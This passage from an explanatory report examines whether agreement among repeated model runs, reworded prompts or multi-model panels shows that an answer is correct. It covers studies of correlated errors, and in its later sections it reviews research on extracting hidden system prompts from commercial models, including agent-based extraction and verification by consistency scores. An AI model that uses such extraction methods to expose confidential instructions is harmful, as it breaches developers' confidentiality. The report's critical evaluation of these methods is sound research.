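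Part of the agreement came from the order of the options. Ding put 48 GPQA questions to GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini 50 times in the original order and 50 times in each of two shuffled orders. The majority answer had the same content in all three orders on only 56% of questions for GPT-4.1 and 35% for GPT-4.1 mini. Both models chose option D about 15% of the time, compared with 25% for an even spread. Runs that use the same order share any such preference, so their agreement can't reveal it.

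In the audit, Ding also simulated a rule that stops sampling once the answers reach a consensus. The rule needed an average of 19.8 runs instead of 50, and the majority answer was wrong just as often, so the extra runs did not make it more accurate. Agreement is therefore useful for deciding when to stop sampling, even where it is a poor reason to trust the answer.

### Why do wrong runs agree?

Wrong runs could agree because a question has one tempting wrong answer that each run independently tends to choose. If they agree more often than this fixed preference would produce, something else links them. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, used Ding's data to measure how much of the agreement a fixed preference explains.

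Their unit is a batch, meaning one person's 50 runs on one question. They kept only the batches whose most common answer was wrong and calculated the share of runs that gave that answer, written $\alpha$. With $p$ as the accuracy of a single run and $C$ as the number of options, their agreement index is

$$\Gamma = \frac{\text{mean of } \alpha \text{ over wrong batches}}{(1-p)/(C-1)}$$

The denominator is the share each wrong option would get if errors were spread evenly. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, $p$ is 0.474 and $C$ is 4, so the denominator is 0.175. The index is 4.94, which means about 87% of the runs in a typical wrong batch gave the same wrong answer.

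The researchers then simulated batches in which every run is independent. In one simulation, each question kept its own difficulty, but wrong runs were equally likely to give any of the wrong options. This produced an index of 2.14, less than half of the observed value. The other simulation also gave each question its own distribution of wrong answers, estimated from the other batches on the same question. The index rose to 4.51, 92% of the observed value.

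The table shows the share of observed agreement that a fixed preference per question reproduces.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct answer | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, step by step | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Gemma4-26B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.00 | 1.01 |
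| Qwen3.5-122B | 1.00 | 1.04 |

For the five open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), a fixed preference accounts for essentially all the agreement among wrong runs. Values slightly above 1 arise because the researchers had only three other batches to estimate each preference from, and a separate simulation of this bias reproduced the excess. These models' runs are therefore independent draws, as the simple picture predicts, and they agree on wrong answers because the probabilities favour those answers. The decomposition doesn't explain where the preferences come from.

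For the GPT-4.1 models, a fixed preference explains 81% to 93% of the agreement on GPQA but only 59% to 78% on AIME. The GPT-4.1 and open models were sampled differently, so it is too early to conclude that GPT-4.1's runs are linked in some way that open models' runs aren't. The GPT-4.1 data all come from many people using their own prompts, while the open-weight data all come from one fixed procedure of four batches of 32 runs per question at a temperature of 0.7. Four of the five open models also got fewer than 6% of AIME answers right, and only Qwen3.5-122B, at 22%, was in the same range as the GPT-4.1 models.

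Differences between prompts could produce the unexplained part. Suppose three people's prompts lead the model to three different wrong answers, each in 90% of that person's batch of runs. An estimate that pools two of the batches predicts that the third will split about evenly between two answers, but 90% of its runs agree. Pooling more batches should increase this error. GPT-4.1 mini with direct answers had about three times as many batches as any other GPT-4.1 combination and the lowest share on both tests.

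Zhang and colleagues also simulated a preference that varies from batch to batch. On AIME, the simulation produced 1.4 to 2.1 times the observed agreement, so such variation is more than enough to explain what a fixed preference can't. They don't claim to have identified the cause, and only a test of GPT-4.1 with one fixed prompt could distinguish between the two explanations.

In the same data, runs within a batch could agree with each other but not with another batch. Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of batches in which GPT-4.1 mini had answered the same question directly. The most common answer differed between the two batches on 40% of GPQA questions and 82% of AIME questions. Even when at least 98% of the runs in one GPQA batch agreed, the most common answer in the other batch was different 17% of the time.

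Such reversals would almost never happen if both batches had drawn from the same probabilities. A difference between the batches, most likely the wording of the prompt, must have changed the answer the model gave most often. An auditor with only the first batch would have seen 50 nearly unanimous runs and no sign that another person's prompt would produce a different answer.

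## Does rewording the question or adding other models expose shared errors?

An auditor who gets ten matching replies of "March 2025" can reword the question to see whether the answer depends on the phrasing, or ask a different model to see whether the answer is specific to the first one. Both checks catch some errors that repeated runs miss, but neither catches an error that stays the same when the wording or model changes.

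### Answers that survive a new prompt

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call it prompt multiplicity when a model's answers to individual questions depend on the prompt but its overall accuracy hardly does. They tested 16 open models, none newer than Llama 3, on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of their prompt changes were not rewordings. On TruthfulQA, which targets popular myths, they put six worked examples in 50 orders. On the medical questions of Med-HALT, they put the answer options in 20 orders. On Wiki-FACTOR, where the model picks the true continuation of a passage, they paraphrased the prompt with an automatic tool.

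They define a question's consistency as the chance that two randomly chosen prompts produce the same answer. If consistency is at least 0.8, they treat the answer as stable across prompts and classify it as either consistently right or consistently wrong. If it is below 0.8, they call the result randomness, even when the standard prompt produces the right answer. With 20 prompts and two competing answers, an 18 to 2 split meets the threshold but a 17 to 3 split does not.

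Overall accuracy can hide a lot of randomness in individual answers. Llama 2 13B Chat got about 35% of the Med-HALT questions right, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point across different orderings of the answer options. Yet on 60.5% of the questions, its answer changed in at least one ordering. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy but changed its answer on only 31% of the questions.

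How many errors a new prompt can expose therefore depends on the kind of error. On Med-HALT much of the output was random, so changing the prompt would reveal many of the errors. On TruthfulQA most errors were consistent. Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up a bus seat to a white passenger. Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier, but the Parks story is much better known. Rewording the question probably wouldn't expose an error like that.

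Ganesh and colleagues also tested four scores that researchers use to detect false answers. These were the model's perplexity on its answer, its entropy across the options, a similarity score from its internal states, and the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. They compared each score's average on each model's right and wrong answers, then on its consistent and inconsistent answers. The averages differed significantly at the 5% level between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of 12 tests, but between right and wrong answers in only 6 of 12. On TruthfulQA, none of the four scores differed significantly between right and wrong answers.

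The results suggest that the detectors' scores track consistency more dependably than correctness and are least useful on popular myths. The researchers go further and conclude that detectors detect consistency rather than correctness. That is slightly too strong, because half the tests did find a difference between right and wrong answers, and averages don't show how well a score sorts individual answers.

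Rewording can also create disagreement that has little to do with what the model learned. When Ganesh and colleagues added passages retrieved from Wikipedia, the models made fewer errors overall, but many consistent errors became random because different paraphrases retrieved different documents. An auditor who compares wordings should therefore turn web search off.

### The case for a panel of different models

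A model trained differently may not repeat the first model's mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested this with four models from different developers: Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Qwen wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem. The self-consistency method chose Qwen's most common answer. The jury method had the other three models each solve the problem once, without seeing the candidates, and chose the candidate whose answer matched the most of theirs. Both methods chose from the same 12 solutions, so any difference in their results comes from how they chose.

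On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the jury raised the number of correct answers from 11 to 17 (36.7% to 56.7%), the maximum possible when choosing among Qwen's candidates. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 72.6% on 674 olympiad problems, and from 43.8% to 46.2% on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU-Pro. On the GPQA science questions, the gain of 2.6 points could be due to chance, but when DeepSeek wrote the candidates, the gain was 6.6 points and statistically significant. Having Qwen score its own candidates was less accurate than taking its majority vote on five of the seven test sets.

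Liu's explanation is that different models' errors are less correlated. The average correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated runs of one model, 0.52 for Qwen models of different sizes and 0.47 for models from different developers. By the formula for the effective number of runs, four answers are equivalent to 1.3 independent ones at a correlation of 0.68 and 1.7 at 0.47, which is a modest improvement.

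It also matters whether models that fail give the same wrong answer. Suppose $M$ models each have a probability $p$ of solving a problem, where $p$ varies from problem to problem, and a model that fails gives one particular tempting answer with probability $s$. Liu calls the rate at which all of them agree on that answer the shared-error floor:

$$\text{floor} = s^M \, \mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-p)^M\bigr]$$

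The expectation is the probability that all $M$ models fail, and it rises with the correlation between their errors. In Liu's model, four models that are each right 60% of the time would all fail on 2.6% of problems if their errors were independent, 18% at a correlation of 0.47 and 26% at 0.68. If $s$ is 0.5, then $s^4$ is 1/16 and the floor is 1.1% at the lower correlation and 1.6% at the higher. If $s$ is 0.9, the floor is 12% and 17%. In this example, how much wrong answers scatter affects the floor much more than the difference in correlation does.

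The measured floors fit this account. The four models never agreed on a wrong answer across 60 AIME problems, but they did on 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions. The GPQA figure represents six questions, and on two of them the models were right but the grading program rejected the format of their answer. On the other four, the errors came from conventions or assumptions that all the models shared. On one question, for instance, they all gave an energy per mole, while the answer key gave it per gram.

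The evidence that lower correlation caused the gains is weaker than the evidence for the gains, because the other panel members may be better than Qwen at some of these problems. Liu checked this by comparing mixed panels with repeated runs of each of the same four models. The strongest support for the correlation explanation came from the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, where the mixed panels were 12.5 to 16.7 points more accurate. On the 2025 AIME and GPQA, the difference was between −0.8 and 3.6 points.

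In that comparison, agreement within one model separated right from wrong answers on the 2024 AIME better than agreement across models did, by 0.10 to 0.13 in AUROC. A mixed panel may therefore be better for choosing an answer but not for judging how far to trust it.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used published answers from 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard. On Helm, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong options at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

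More accurate models matched more often, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, a model with accuracy one standard deviation above average matched others about 5.5 points more often, while sharing a company added only 2.2 points. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. Coming from different companies is therefore poor evidence that two models are independent.

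Random guessing is a weak baseline because some wrong options are more tempting than others. In an exploratory check, Ding used a stricter baseline that preserves how often each model gives each answer. The GPT models and the two smaller of three Claude models still chose the same wrong answers more often than expected under that baseline.

These overlaps limit how much a vote can help. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to decide, for 1,000 pairs of sentences, whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the correct answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, so the nine votes were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would produce fewer than one such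 pair.

The majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs, almost the same as the best single model (71.8%). Kohli estimates that a vote among models with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the vote was 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate than the best model.

Choosing models from different developers didn't prevent shared errors. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from two companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Using only the best model from each developer lowered the effective number of votes to 1.93. Having the models reason before answering lowered it to 1.94, and rewording the instructions barely changed it (2.17). Shared errors can therefore persist under a new prompt as well.

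Some of these errors may be defensible readings, since Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which the annotators disagreed. But the effective number was still only 2.67 on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of annotators agreed.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found a similar loss from voting. Fifteen models answered 305 legal questions with four options each. Their majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. (If this average includes questions that only one model got wrong, it overstates the overlap, because a single answer always matches itself.)

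Whether majority voting helps depends on the alternative. The researchers conclude that it doesn't, but the vote was more accurate than 11 of the 15 models and about ten percentage points above their average of 74.6%, so it would have helped someone who didn't know which model was best.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models collectively know the answers, but it isn't evidence of that, because 15 models guessing at random among four options would include at least one right answer 98.7% of the time ($1-0.75^{15}$).

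Two of the hardest questions were about a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and at most one of the 15 models answered each correctly. Random guessing would have produced about four correct answers per question. Models that lack the necessary information may lean towards the same wrong answers even when they come from different developers, though two questions are very little evidence.

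### The formula for false agreement

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. False agreement is the event that both models accept the same false claim. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that the two models accept, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between these errors. The covariance of the errors is the probability that both models err, minus $p_1p_2$. It also equals $\rho$ times the two standard deviations, so the rate of false agreement is

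$$\text{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are independent, they both accept the same false claim at a rate of $p_1p_2$. Positive correlation between their errors raises that rate. For example, if each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, they falsely agree on $0.04 + 0.058$, or 9.8%, of false claims. If replacing one of them with an equally accurate model from another family lowers the correlation to 0.26, false agreement falls to 8.2%. But if the replacement is slightly less accurate and accepts 25% of false claims, false agreement is 9.5%, and the benefit almost disappears. Better accuracy has a much larger effect, since two models that each accept 10% of false claims would falsely agree on 4.2%, even at the original correlation of 0.36.

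Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets. They read each model's judgment from its output (the probability it gave to answering "Yes") and from a probe trained on its internal states. Many models answer "Yes" too readily, so the researchers adjusted the outputs to accept as many claims as the probes did. After this adjustment, pairs of outputs both accepted 13.3% of false claims, compared with 9.1% for pairs of probes. The probes did better because they were more accurate, not because their errors were less correlated (0.28, compared with 0.25 for the outputs).

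Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation but did not consistently reduce false agreement. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation was 0.42 within families and 0.35 across them, while false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Part of the reason is that two of the families contained just one model each, and both models were less accurate than average. They could appear only in cross-family pairs, which made those pairs look worse. Without them, false agreement still fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and stayed at 8.4% with the other. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, so a moderate drop in correlation lowers false agreement by about one percentage point. By contrast, false agreement in individual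 pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%. An auditor choosing a second model would do better to measure its errors on similar questions than to rely on its family. The family comparison might differ for text outputs, which are all an outside auditor can see.

### Contradictions can prove an error

The formula for false agreement requires ground truth, but Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to prove without it that some shared errors exist. They pair each claim with its complement, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72", so that exactly one of the two is true. A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, even if nobody knows which claim is false.

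In their worked example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, both models also accept the true claim, so the contradiction exposes the shared error. In the other 4, at least one model rejects the true claim, so there is only one claim in the pair that both models accept, just as there would be if they were both right. Those 4 errors can't be detected without ground truth, so the contradictions show only that false agreement is at least 6%, when it is actually 10%.

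More questions of the same kind wouldn't reveal those 4 errors. If the other claim in each of these pairs were true, the models' recorded answers would be the same but their agreement would be correct, so the answers alone can't distinguish the two cases. The method gives a minimum for shared error, but it can't rule out that everything the models agree on is false.

Gorbett and colleagues say their method extends the single-model consistency checks that Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2024). Such checks can prove that a model has made an error but not that it is correct, because a model that accepted every false claim and rejected every true one would pass them all.

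In the tests on real datasets, contradictions exposed 71% to 98% of the false agreement between model outputs, depending on the dataset. Much of that came from the models' tendency to say "Yes" to everything, and correcting for it lowered the range to 30% to 78%. After this correction, on three of the four datasets used for this test, 8% to 37% of the claims that a typical pair of models both accepted were false, but contradictions alone could prove only 2% to 11% false. The method exposes the least false agreement when models are trained to answer complementary claims consistently, because their remaining errors rarely contradict each other.

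The auditor could ask the model in separate conversations whether its training data contains any document written after March 2025, and whether it contains none. If the model says yes to both or no to both, one answer must be wrong. If the answers are consistent, the auditor has learned little, because a model that always invents the same date would also be consistent. The test also requires that exactly one of the claims be true, since a model can truthfully accept both "the data includes documents from before March 2025" and "the data includes documents from after March 2025".

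### When a second model helps

The favourable and unfavourable studies disagree partly because they used different baselines. Liu compared a panel mainly with repeated runs of one model, while both Kohli and Manrique et al. compared their panels with the best member. Liu acknowledges that a vote doesn't beat the strongest member when the members differ greatly in strength. On a set of programming problems, Liu's panel was right 90.9% of the time, and its best member 93.3%. In the Colombian test, the models' accuracy ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%, so weaker models could easily outvote the strong ones. An auditor who already knows which model is best at a task should use that model's answer and treat the others as a check.

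A panel looks more useful as a check than its voting record suggests. The published counts allow the same calculation for both Liu's and Kohli's panels. The last column shows how much unanimity multiplied the odds that the majority answer was right.

| Panel | Questions | Majority right, all questions | Right when unanimous | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, 4 models | MATH-500 (competition maths) | 95.6% | 99.5% | 10 |
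| Liu, 4 models | GPQA (graduate science) | 36.9% | 76.9% | 5.7 |
| Liu, 4 models | OlympiadBench (olympiad maths) | 73.4% | 92.5% | 4.5 |
| Kohli, 9 models | Sentence pairs | 72.0% | 90.9% | 3.9 |
| Liu, 4 models | MMLU-Pro (up to ten options) | 45.8% | 70.2% | 2.8 |
| Liu, 4 models | GSM8K (school maths) | 97.3% | 98.5% | 1.8 |

Kohli's vote hardly beat the best of the nine models, but unanimity among them still multiplied the odds of a right answer by 3.9. In the tests by Arana and colleagues, unanimity among five runs of one model multiplied the odds by 2.3, but the questions were different, so the comparison is rough. The factor of 10 and the GPQA factor are also imprecise, because the first depends on only two unanimous errors and the second on 26 unanimous answers. The low factor on GSM8K may partly reflect mistakes in the answer key, which would count against all the models at once.

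Question format also affects the results. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, points out that no vote can be right on a question that every member gets wrong. All 67 models in the study failed on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could exceed 94.8% accuracy on that set. When Chen asked the GPQA questions without answer options, the share that every model got wrong rose to 12.7%. With options, some model in a large group will usually pick the right one by luck, so multiple choice hides questions that no model can answer. It also makes wrong answers more likely to match.

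Chen also proves that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three models each get half the questions wrong, and the errors of any two are independent, so their correlation is zero. If on each question either exactly one model fails or all three do, and the four possible patterns are equally likely, all three fail together on a quarter of the questions. If instead either none or exactly two fail on each question, again with equally likely patterns, the three never fail together. An auditor who relies on unanimity should therefore count unanimous errors on questions with known answers instead of inferring their rate from pairwise correlations.

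The studies also measure overlap in different ways. Tan and colleagues found that one model shared only 9.6% of another's self-consistent errors, while Kim and colleagues found that wrong answers matched 60% of the time on Helm. The figures are compatible because Kim's covers only questions both models got wrong. If a second model failed on 16% of the questions the first got wrong, and gave the same wrong answer in 60% of those failures, the overlap would be 9.6%. A second model helps mainly when it can answer questions the first can't, because when both are wrong they often give the same answer.

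A second model is therefore most useful for problems that it can work out for itself and that have many possible wrong answers, such as competition maths. Code is similar. In Liu's test, programs written by four models passed the tests 95.2% of the time when all four programs behaved identically and 52.9% of the time when they didn't. A second model is less useful for popular myths, shared conventions and multiple-choice questions with one tempting wrong option.

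Another company's model is least useful for checking a fact it had no way to learn. If the developer of the model being probed never published the date of its newest training document, the other model can only guess the date or repeat a guess from the web. If both models give "March 2025", they may share a source or a default answer.

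## Can agreement confirm recovered hidden text, such as a system prompt?

The auditor's model might answer "March 2025" in every run because its system prompt contains that date. A system prompt is text the developer puts before every conversation, usually hidden from the user. It typically gives the model's name, its tools, and rules about format and refusals. The one Anthropic published for Claude 3 in March 2024 also included the date Claude's knowledge base was last updated, August 2023. If the auditor's model has a similar line in its prompt, ten matching replies show only that it repeats the line reliably.

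*Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) analysed 407 system prompts from 62 companies, most of which outsiders had recovered or reconstructed. A rough automatic classification assigned 58% of the words to tools and procedures and about 5% to safety policy.

Outsiders want the real text of a system prompt because a small change to it can change how a model behaves. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok told users that its creators had instructed it to accept "white genocide" as real. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised changes, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025). Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reported that xAI then began publishing Grok's prompts. When Grok produced antisemitic posts that July, xAI blamed certain lines in the prompt, but the programmer Simon Willison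 (2025) pointed out on his blog that those lines had never appeared in the published versions.

Other companies publish only part of the text or none. Anthropic's *System prompts* gives only one version for each current model, the one used in some chats with web search off. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta disclosed no system prompts for their frontier systems.

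People who try to recover a system prompt from a model's replies have to decide whether the text they get is genuine. A model can write a convincing prompt that nobody gave it, or repeat a document it learned in training. If several runs produce the same text, the model probably isn't making it up afresh each time, but the text could still come from the system prompt, from training, or from a tendency to describe AI assistants in a standard way.

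### A classifier trained on known prompts

In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito used prompts they already knew to test whether agreement could identify genuine text. They gave 11 models short prompts, such as an instruction to act as a food critic, and collected up to 105 recovered versions of each. They expected versions that agreed with each other to be less likely to be invented.

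They trained a classifier on 16,000 recovered texts with known originals, rather than setting an agreement threshold by hand. The classifier reads one recovered text alongside others from the same prompt and estimates how much of the true prompt that text contains. They average this estimate over different orderings of the other texts, then pick the text with the highest average. Training on known originals let the classifier learn how much agreement to expect among wrong texts, which is the rate $c$ in the Bayesian formula.

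The standard for success was a match in wording. In the stricter version, every sentence of the true prompt had to appear exactly in the recovered text. The looser version required

$$\frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence}}{\text{length of the true prompt}} \ge 0.9$$

where the longest common subsequence is the longest series of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Suppose the prompt is "Answer briefly and never mention the price" and the recovered text is "Answer briefly and do not mention the price". Counting words as tokens, the two share six of the prompt's seven, or 86%, so the recovered text fails even though its meaning is right.

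In the paper's main results, when the classifier was at least 90% confident, its pick matched the true prompt more than 90% of the time on every test set for every model except Alpaca-7B, where the figure was 80%.

However, most of the chosen texts were right even without this confidence filter. For the ten models other than Alpaca, between 84% and 95% met the looser standard. For Alpaca the figure was 68%, so the filter roughly doubled the odds that a text was right. These unfiltered figures already benefit from agreement, because the classifier used it to choose the texts.

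The study also gave every model a hidden prompt, so it didn't test what the classifier does when there is nothing to recover. The prompts were short, and a classifier trained on them may not work as well on longer ones. The Claude prompts that Patsakis and colleagues examined average about 3,000 words in their published form.

Zhang and colleagues then recovered text from commercial products. For Claude 3 Sonnet, they could compare the recovered text with the prompt Anthropic had published nine days earlier. The two matched closely, but the recovered text lacked three sentences and had one extra. Several separately obtained versions had the same differences, so the researchers thought Anthropic had probably updated the prompt in the meantime. That is plausible, but the model could also have left out the same sentences every time, and the versions would agree in either case.

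### When the copies are identical

In everyday use, people often make the same inference without a classifier. In July 2025 OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, and Willison tried several ways of recovering its instructions. They all returned the same text, "so I think I've got the real prompt", he wrote. He had other reasons to think so. OpenAI had announced that study mode ran on custom system instructions, so he knew a hidden text existed. The recovered text also fitted the company's description of the behaviour it wanted, such as encouraging active participation.

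Long identical copies are much stronger evidence than matching one-word answers. Suppose two runs are inventing a text and have a 99.9% chance of choosing the same next token at each step. They would produce the same 14,000 tokens with probability $0.999^{14{,}000}$, less than one in a million. This calculation applies only if the temperature is above zero.

Agreement between runs can be evidence that recovered text is real, but it doesn't guarantee that the text is completely accurate. In late 2025 Richard Weiss was recovering the system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5 when the model included a section called "soul_overview". He knew that recent Claude models often invent sections at the start of their system prompt, so he generated the text ten more times. The only difference was one missing parenthetical remark. Willison (2025), in *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document*, reported that Amanda Askell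 of Anthropic then confirmed that the document was real. She said that most recovered versions were faithful to it, though not always completely accurate.

But Anthropic had used the document to train the model, not as part of the system prompt. Agreement had correctly indicated that the text was real, but the model was wrong about where it came from. Willison (2026) noted in *Claude's new constitution* that Anthropic published the full document, more than 35,000 tokens long, in January 2026. Askell had said in December that the text was still changing, so the published version is an imperfect check on what Weiss recovered.

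### The consistency score in *Just Ask*

Most recovered prompts don't repeat word for word. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, used an automated agent to recover text from 41 commercial models in January 2026, and they measured agreement by meaning. Their consistency score uses embedding similarity, written "sim" below. If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are texts from the same recovery method and $B$ is a text from a different method, the score is

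$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{sim}(A_1,A_2)+\text{sim}(A_1,B)}{2}$$

For Claude Opus 4.5, same-method similarity was 0.891 and cross-method similarity was 0.856, which gives a score of 0.874. The researchers counted a recovery as successful if the score was at least 0.7, a threshold they chose after looking at scores from successful and failed attempts.

All 41 models passed, which the paper reports as a 100% success rate. At a threshold of 0.75, 90.2% would have passed, falling to 73.2% at 0.80 and 46.3% at 0.85. The success rate therefore depends heavily on the threshold, and a threshold that every model passes can't separate genuine recoveries from false ones.

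It is also unclear how many of the scores rest on repeated attempts. The full results list same-method and cross-method similarity for every model, but according to the caption, the researchers recorded same-method similarity for 2 models and cross-method similarity for 32. For MiniMax M2.1, the paper describes a single attempt with "no additional validation needed", although a similarity score requires at least two texts.

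Zheng and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that consistent texts are accurate. First, they compared some recovered texts with known originals. The text from Grok 4.1 Fast had a similarity of 0.89 to the prompt xAI had published, and the text from one component of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a similarity of 0.94 to a prompt that other people had taken from the program's files. Both texts also had high consistency scores, about 0.9. Second, the researchers report a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the true prompt.

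The two comparisons are good evidence that the method can recover real instructions. However, neither system was hard to question, and the paper calls Grok the most transparent model tested. For two open-source programs whose prompts are public in their source code, the similarity between the recovered text and the original was 0.872 for Gemini CLI and 0.671 for Codex CLI. The paper doesn't give consistency scores for these two programs, so we can't tell whether those scores would have predicted the difference.

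The Grok match also doesn't prove that the text came from a system prompt. The researchers reached Grok through an API, but SpaceXAI (xAI's current name on GitHub) says the published prompts are for its chat assistant and its bot on X. A model could also have learned a published prompt in training. Willison similarly suggested that Grok 4 Heavy might have found the regular Grok 4's prompt by searching the web.

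### Does consistency predict accuracy?

The correlation of 0.94 is less helpful than it looks, because the researchers measured it across the turns of conversations, which aren't separate runs. A longer conversation yields more text, which can raise both consistency and similarity to the true prompt. The correlation therefore doesn't necessarily mean that, among conversations of the same length, the more consistent ones come closer to the true prompt.

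Comparing texts recovered from different models or prompts requires knowing whether a higher consistency score means a more accurate text. The paper allows a rough check, because the researchers also planted a known prompt in four models and measured how much of its meaning could be recovered. Three of these models also appear in the main test. The table compares their consistency scores from the main test with the accuracy of the text recovered from the planted prompt when it contained no instruction to keep it secret.

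| Model | Consistency score in the main test | Similarity to the planted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.909 | 0.790 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.874 | 0.600 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.850 | 0.702 |

Accuracy was lower than consistency for all three models, and Claude scored higher than Gemini on consistency but recovered a less accurate text. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and the two columns involve different prompts. Still, a consistency score of 0.87 does not mean the text is 87% accurate.

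Even the accuracy figures may be too high, because the researchers built the planted prompts from text they had recovered earlier from the same models. A model that ignored the planted prompt and described itself as before might still produce something similar. Using invented facts, like those in the planted-answer studies, would avoid this problem.

The score is also doubtful because many of the recovered texts are generic. The researchers classified only 2% of them (Grok's) as verbatim, 29% as having detailed rules and priorities, and 68% as having only a basic identity and general guidelines. In the paper's worked example of agreement, two texts with a similarity of 0.891 describe an assistant that is helpful, safe and honest and declines harmful requests. The paper counts this as a successful recovery "with high confidence", although the description would fit almost any commercial assistant.

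This also limits what the recovered texts can show about the industry. Zheng and colleagues report that 96% of them mention avoiding harm, 91% helpfulness and 89% honesty, and infer that developers have adopted the same principles in their prompts. But models that learned in training to describe themselves in these terms would produce the same figures without such prompts. They acknowledge that when the original prompt isn't public, the score measures agreement across attempts, not accuracy.

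Different prompts can also have very similar embeddings. Patsakis and colleagues compared several thousand pairs of prompts. Among the closest were those for the coding agents Devin and Amp, with a similarity of 0.915, and those for Meta AI and ChatGPT-5.5, with 0.868. Both pairs shared almost no wording. The study used a different embedding model, so these figures don't translate directly into a threshold for *Just Ask*, but they show that two texts can score well above 0.8 without being versions of the same prompt.

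### Was there a hidden prompt to recover?

*Just Ask* treats every model as having a system prompt, but some may not have had one. The 41 models included 23 with public weights and 6 community versions of other models. The Future of Life Institute notes that when a model's weights are public, the user or the hosting service chooses the system prompt. The researchers reached the models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers.

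Qwen3-235B, one of the open models, ships without a default system prompt, according to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025). Unless OpenRouter or the host behind it added one, there was no prompt to recover. Yet Qwen3 scored 0.86, higher than 27 of the other 40 models. If Qwen3 had no hidden prompt, a lower score for another model is poor evidence that the other model has one.

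Other open models do have a default prompt. In *fix-default-system-prompt*, bigmoyan, a developer at Moonshot AI, corrected the company's public template because it sometimes omitted the default prompt. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking had the highest score, at 0.930. The recovered text could be compared directly with the public template, which would be a better test than comparing recovered texts with each other.

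It is just as unclear whether some closed models have a system prompt to recover. The researchers reached Claude Opus 4.5 through Anthropic's API, and Anthropic states that updates to the system prompts for its apps don't apply there. In one attempt, the model described its principles but denied having a document it could quote. The recovered text may therefore reflect training, including the document that Weiss found, rather than a system prompt. OpenAI, by contrast, does seem to add hidden text to API requests for GPT-5, so an outsider can't assume that a model reached through an API has a system prompt or that it lacks one.

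A null control would address this uncertainty by applying the same probe where nothing is hidden and measuring how much agreement arises anyway. *Just Ask* doesn't report one, and no other published study of recovered system prompts appears to either. Without one, nobody knows how often a model with no system prompt would score above 0.7.

### Models that name the wrong developer

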